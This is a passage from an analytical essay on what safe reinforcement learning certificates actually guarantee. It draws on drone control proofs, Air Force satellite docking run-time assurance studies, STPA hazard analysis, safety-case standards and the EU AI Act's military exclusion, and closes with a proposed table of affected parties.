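The first term is the controller's pull back towards the path. The second is the push from changes in the path itself, and $\bar r$ limits how abrupt these can be. Far enough up the bowl, the pull is at least as strong as the push, so the drone can't climb any higher. If $\rho$ is the height of the rim, then

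$$V(z(0)) \le \rho \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; |z_\ell(t)| \le \bar z_\ell \;\text{ for every error } \ell \text{ and every time } t \ge 0$$

where $\bar z_\ell$ is the largest allowed value of error $\ell$. All 81 controllers share the same bowl, so the guarantee holds whichever one the agent picks, even when it picks at random early in training. This is an elegant result, because the agent can learn freely without a shield. After training, its hovering error was 18% smaller than that of a single fixed controller.

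The proof assumes an exact model, motors that never reach their limits and sensors with no delay. Tsai and colleagues also tested the drone outside these assumptions. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, it stayed safe in all 200 flights, compared with 2% of flights for an agent whose 81 controllers had no shared certificate. This result is encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee it. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. The tests also define safety differently, as staying at least 15 centimetres above the ground, within 6 metres sideways and below a tilt of about 60 degrees.

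Tsai and colleagues state that safety in the proof means only keeping these errors within bounds, and that the certificate doesn't imply any other physical limit. The safe set therefore mainly protects the drone and its mission. It can help protect a bystander if someone plans the path with her in mind. If the path stays two metres from her chair and the position error can't exceed half a metre, the centre of the drone stays at least a metre and a half away. But the planner has to choose that two-metre distance, because the proof doesn't require it. In the tests, the drone flew just over a metre, at a height of between 1 and 1.25 metres. Even with no tracking error, it could hit the face of a seven-year-old standing in its path.

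### From a bounded cost to a safe system

To get from a certificate to the conclusion that a system is safe for some party X, an engineer needs four premises:

1. In the model, the policy keeps the cost within its limit.
2. The cost registers every serious harm that the system could do to X.
3. The limit is low enough for X to reasonably accept.
4. The model matches the conditions in which the system will work.

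The mathematics supports only the first. To see why it can't support the second, let $c$ be the cost and $h$ the harm to X at each step. A limit on the total of $c$ says nothing about the total of $h$ unless the two are linked, for example by

$$h(s,a) \le k\,c(s,a) \;\text{ for every state and action} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J_h(\pi) \le k\,J_c(\pi) \le k\,d$$

If the inequality on the left holds for some number $k$, the certificate covers X. But if there is a situation in which $h$ is positive and $c$ is zero, the agent could stay in it for a whole run without adding to its cost. No proof about $c$ alone can rule this out, because $h$ doesn't appear in it. Evidence for the inequality has to come from accident records, injury studies, hazard analysis and the people at risk.

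The third premise is partly a moral claim. A flawless proof could show that a system stays within a limit of one broken wrist a month, and that limit could still be unacceptable to the people at risk. Injury data can show how bad a permitted event is, but whether X should have to accept it is a matter for law, consent and argument.

Testing has to support the fourth premise, and small errors in a model can matter a great deal. Suppose a certificate correctly shows a cost of zero in the model over a run of 1,000 steps. In the real world, each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that the model excludes, such as a sensor freezing, and every step after that event is unsafe. The average cost per run is then

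$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\bigl(1 - 0.9999^{\,t-1}\bigr) \approx 48$$

which is nearly twice the usual benchmark limit of 25. Mathematicians can strengthen a certificate by proving it for a whole range of models, as Rao and colleagues do with their worst-case disturbances. This helps a lot, but someone still has to check that the real disturbances fall within the range.

### One proof for a repair and an intrusion

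Satellite docking shows how much the second premise can leave open. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their partners have studied docking for several years using run-time assurance, their name for a shield that checks each command before the spacecraft carries it out.

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) have an active satellite, the "deputy", approach a passive one, the "chief". They define the system as safe if the deputy always obeys two speed limits. If $r$ is its position relative to the chief in metres and $v$ is its velocity in metres per second, the limits are

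$$\|v\| \le 0.2 + 0.0041\,\|r\|, \qquad |v_x|,\,|v_y|,\,|v_z| \le 10$$

The first limit makes the deputy slow down as it gets closer to the chief. It allows 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre, 0.6 at 100 metres and 0.2 at contact. Dunlap and colleagues also derive how strong the deputy's thrusters must be so that it can always stay within the limits, assuming the chief follows a circular orbit.

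They then simulated an approach from almost ten kilometres away, using an aggressive conventional controller with no safety rules. On its own, the controller broke the limits, but with any of four filters added, the deputy stayed within them. One filter, however, kept switching rapidly between the main controller and its backup. The slowest filter took 13 times as long to compute as the fastest, which matters on a satellite with a modest processor.

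In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) applied filters of this kind to learning agents. They trained 880 agents on three tasks, two of which involved docking, and tested them with the filter on and off. The table shows how often the agents docked successfully with one type of filter and one learning algorithm.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
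|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty for triggering the filter | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty for triggering the filter | 89% | 92% |

Some agents learned to rely on the filter instead of flying carefully, so a certificate for an agent with its filter doesn't cover the same agent without it.

Hamilton and colleagues define safety as not violating any specified constraint, which by their own figures can differ from not crashing. Their speed limit rises half as fast with distance as the one above, so it allows about 0.24 metres per second at 20 metres. But they count a deputy as having crashed if it moves faster than 0.2 metres per second within 20 metres of the chief. A deputy that arrives at 0.22 metres per second therefore counts as having crashed even though it obeys the speed limit, so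 a proof that it obeys the limit would not prove that it avoids a crash. The gap is small and easy to close, for instance by measuring distance from the edge of the 20-metre zone.

The laboratory's later work covers much more than speed. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) list 11 kinds of constraint, first drawn from a hazard analysis. Several protect the deputy and its mission. It must not overheat, run down its battery, use too much fuel, point delicate sensors at the Sun or lose contact with the ground. Others protect both satellites. The deputy must keep its distance, slow down as it approaches, and follow a path on which it would drift past the chief if its thrusters failed. These also help everyone else with a spacecraft nearby, since a collision would scatter debris.

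AFRL's fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* (2024) describes how a mistake could lead to the loss of billions of dollars, priceless data and, for the military, the lives of soldiers who rely on satellite images and communications. Most of these losses would fall on the satellite's owner and the people it serves.

None of the constraints depends on who owns the chief or whether the owner wants another satellite to approach it. A satellite sent to photograph, jam or seize a rival's satellite could use the same filter with the same proof, because it would also need to avoid crashing, overheating and running out of fuel. Hobbs and colleagues describe the programme as research for satellite servicing, and neither their paper nor the docking studies describes a hostile mission.

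Some of the guarantees even work against the unwilling owner. One constraint stops the deputy from travelling too far from the chief, which would keep an intruder close by. The programme also worked with researchers at Stanford to prove that a deputy controlled by a small docking network would never hit the chief too fast and would eventually reach it from anywhere in a bounded region. The owner might welcome the first guarantee, but the second means that an intruder starting in that region would reach her spacecraft. Her best hope may be to fire the chief's thrusters, because the docking model assumes a passive chief and the proof no longer applies if the chief moves away.

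This kind of research is useful to both civilian and military operators. *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees*, by Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, notes growing commercial and government interest in close approaches. *SCoCaT* (2026), a docking paper with European Union funding, cites the Air Force work.

The filter's operators can also change what it protects. The prototype interface that Hobbs and colleagues describe lets them rank the constraints, change their values and turn them on or off for each mission. This is sensible because a satellite may need to overheat a component to avoid a collision. But a certificate that covers all the constraints no longer applies once an operator turns one off.

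### Starting from what people could lose

Hazard analysis can supply much of the evidence for the second premise, especially if it begins with losses instead of available sensors. One such method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from her broad idea of a loss. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, applied it to a planned flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A safety pilot would be on board the wingman. The analysis has these steps:

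1. List the losses. Here they were death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission.
2. List the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as flying too close to another aircraft or to the ground.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint, such as a minimum separation.
4. Draw a diagram of who and what controls the aircraft, including the people on the ground.
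5. For each command in the diagram, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop too soon.
6. Work out how each dangerous case could arise, and write requirements to prevent it.

With such a list, an engineer can trace each constraint to a loss and see what the filter leaves out. In this test, the collision filter would calculate only the distance between the wingman and the lead aircraft. A minimum altitude would guard against hitting the ground, and the safety pilot would be responsible for avoiding other traffic. A certificate for the filter would therefore cover only part of the separation constraint, and the rest would depend on flight rules and the safety pilot.

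A failed mission counts as a loss partly because pilots would have to take the risk of flying it again. Entering prohibited airspace counts partly because another country might see it as aggression. Someone who applied the same reasoning to satellites could easily add a loss for the chief's owner, with the hazard that the deputy approaches without permission. The constraint might require the deputy to stay at least 50 kilometres from any satellite whose owner has not agreed to the visit. A filter could enforce this, given a list of permissions.

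But in STPA, a loss is something unacceptable to the stakeholders, so someone has to decide who they are. If nobody invites the chief's owner or considers her interests, even a careful analysis can omit her loss.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Each of the four premises would be a claim in the safety case, with the certificate as evidence for the first and the hazard analysis as evidence for the second. A reviewer could then reject one claim without having to dispute the mathematics. Safety cases are used for both civilian and military systems, and Britain's Ministry of Defence requires them for its equipment.

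Two civilian standards show what this looks like for self-driving cars. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many things the argument must address but sets no single score a vehicle has to reach. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Engineers using it look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, which can show whether the model matches the road. Both methods would transfer to docking satellites and weapons, though neither standard was written for them.

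The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks to people outside the company that buys the system. However, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company is responsible. The recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, describe international law as the more suitable framework for military systems.

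Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies to docking software that a company sells to both a servicing firm and an air force, but not to a version made only for the air force, even if the code and certificate are identical. The civilian version may not face strict duties either, because these apply mainly to listed products and uses, and satellite docking isn't listed.

### Should an algorithm care what the cost means?

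Many researchers would say that deciding whose harm counts is not their job. An algorithm that keeps a number below a limit is a general tool, like a method for solving equations. It is useful because it works equally well for insulin doses, joint torques and satellite speeds. Its inventor can't foresee every use, and an engineer who knows the hospital or the orbit is better placed to choose the cost function. If researchers had to specify who could be harmed for every theorem, their papers would be longer but no more correct.

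This is right as a defence of the mathematics, since the proof by Tsai and colleagues would be no better if it mentioned pedestrians. It is also sensible for algorithm experts and hazard experts to divide the work, provided that the hazard experts do their part and the algorithm experts don't write as if that part were already done.

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often imply a broader guarantee than they prove. Rao and colleagues open by comparing safe reinforcement learning to the "harm-free exploration" of living things, but their theorem concerns a margin $g(s)$ that could measure anything. A buyer or a commander may read the opening and the word "safe" in the title but never reach the definitions. Tsai and colleagues avoided this problem by adding one sentence about what their certificate covers.

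Algorithms are also less neutral than the defence suggests, because each suits some harms better than others. The method by Wachi and colleagues learns about costs by running the policy and measuring what happens. This works well for frequent, mild events such as wheel slips but badly for deaths, because an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a death to be 95% sure that the policy kills someone in fewer than one run in 1,000. The inventor of an algorithm usually knows better than later users which harms it suits, and should tell them.

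### A table to publish with the certificate

Researchers could show all this in a short table with one row for each party the system could affect. The table below uses a suggested format, not an existing standard, and describes the three-dimensional docking agent that Hamilton and colleagues trained with a penalty for triggering the filter.

| Party | Harm or damage | Term | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
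| Deputy's owner | Satellite wrecked in a collision | Speed at a given distance | 0.2 m/s, plus 0.002 m/s per metre | Simulation only; at 20 metres, the limit allows speeds that count as a crash |
| Willing chief's owner | Satellite damaged in a collision | Same | Same | Same |
| Unwilling chief's owner | Spying, interference or seizure | None | None | None |
| Other spacecraft and their crews | Debris from a collision | Same speed limit, indirectly | Same | No simulation of debris |
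| People who use the chief's services | Interrupted service | None, apart from preventing collisions | None | None |
| The mission | Failure to dock | Reward of 1 for docking | None | Docked in 89% of tests with the filter on and 92% with it off |

Hamilton and colleagues were studying how filters affect learning and had no reason to simulate spies, so an entry of "None" isn't necessarily a criticism. A company that wanted to use the agent to refuel satellites could see from these entries what was missing. It could fill in the third row with a rule about consent, using signed permissions as evidence. The fifth row would take more work. Even a gentle docking could turn the chief's antenna away from the Earth for an hour, so the company would have to ask the chief's operator who depends on the signal.
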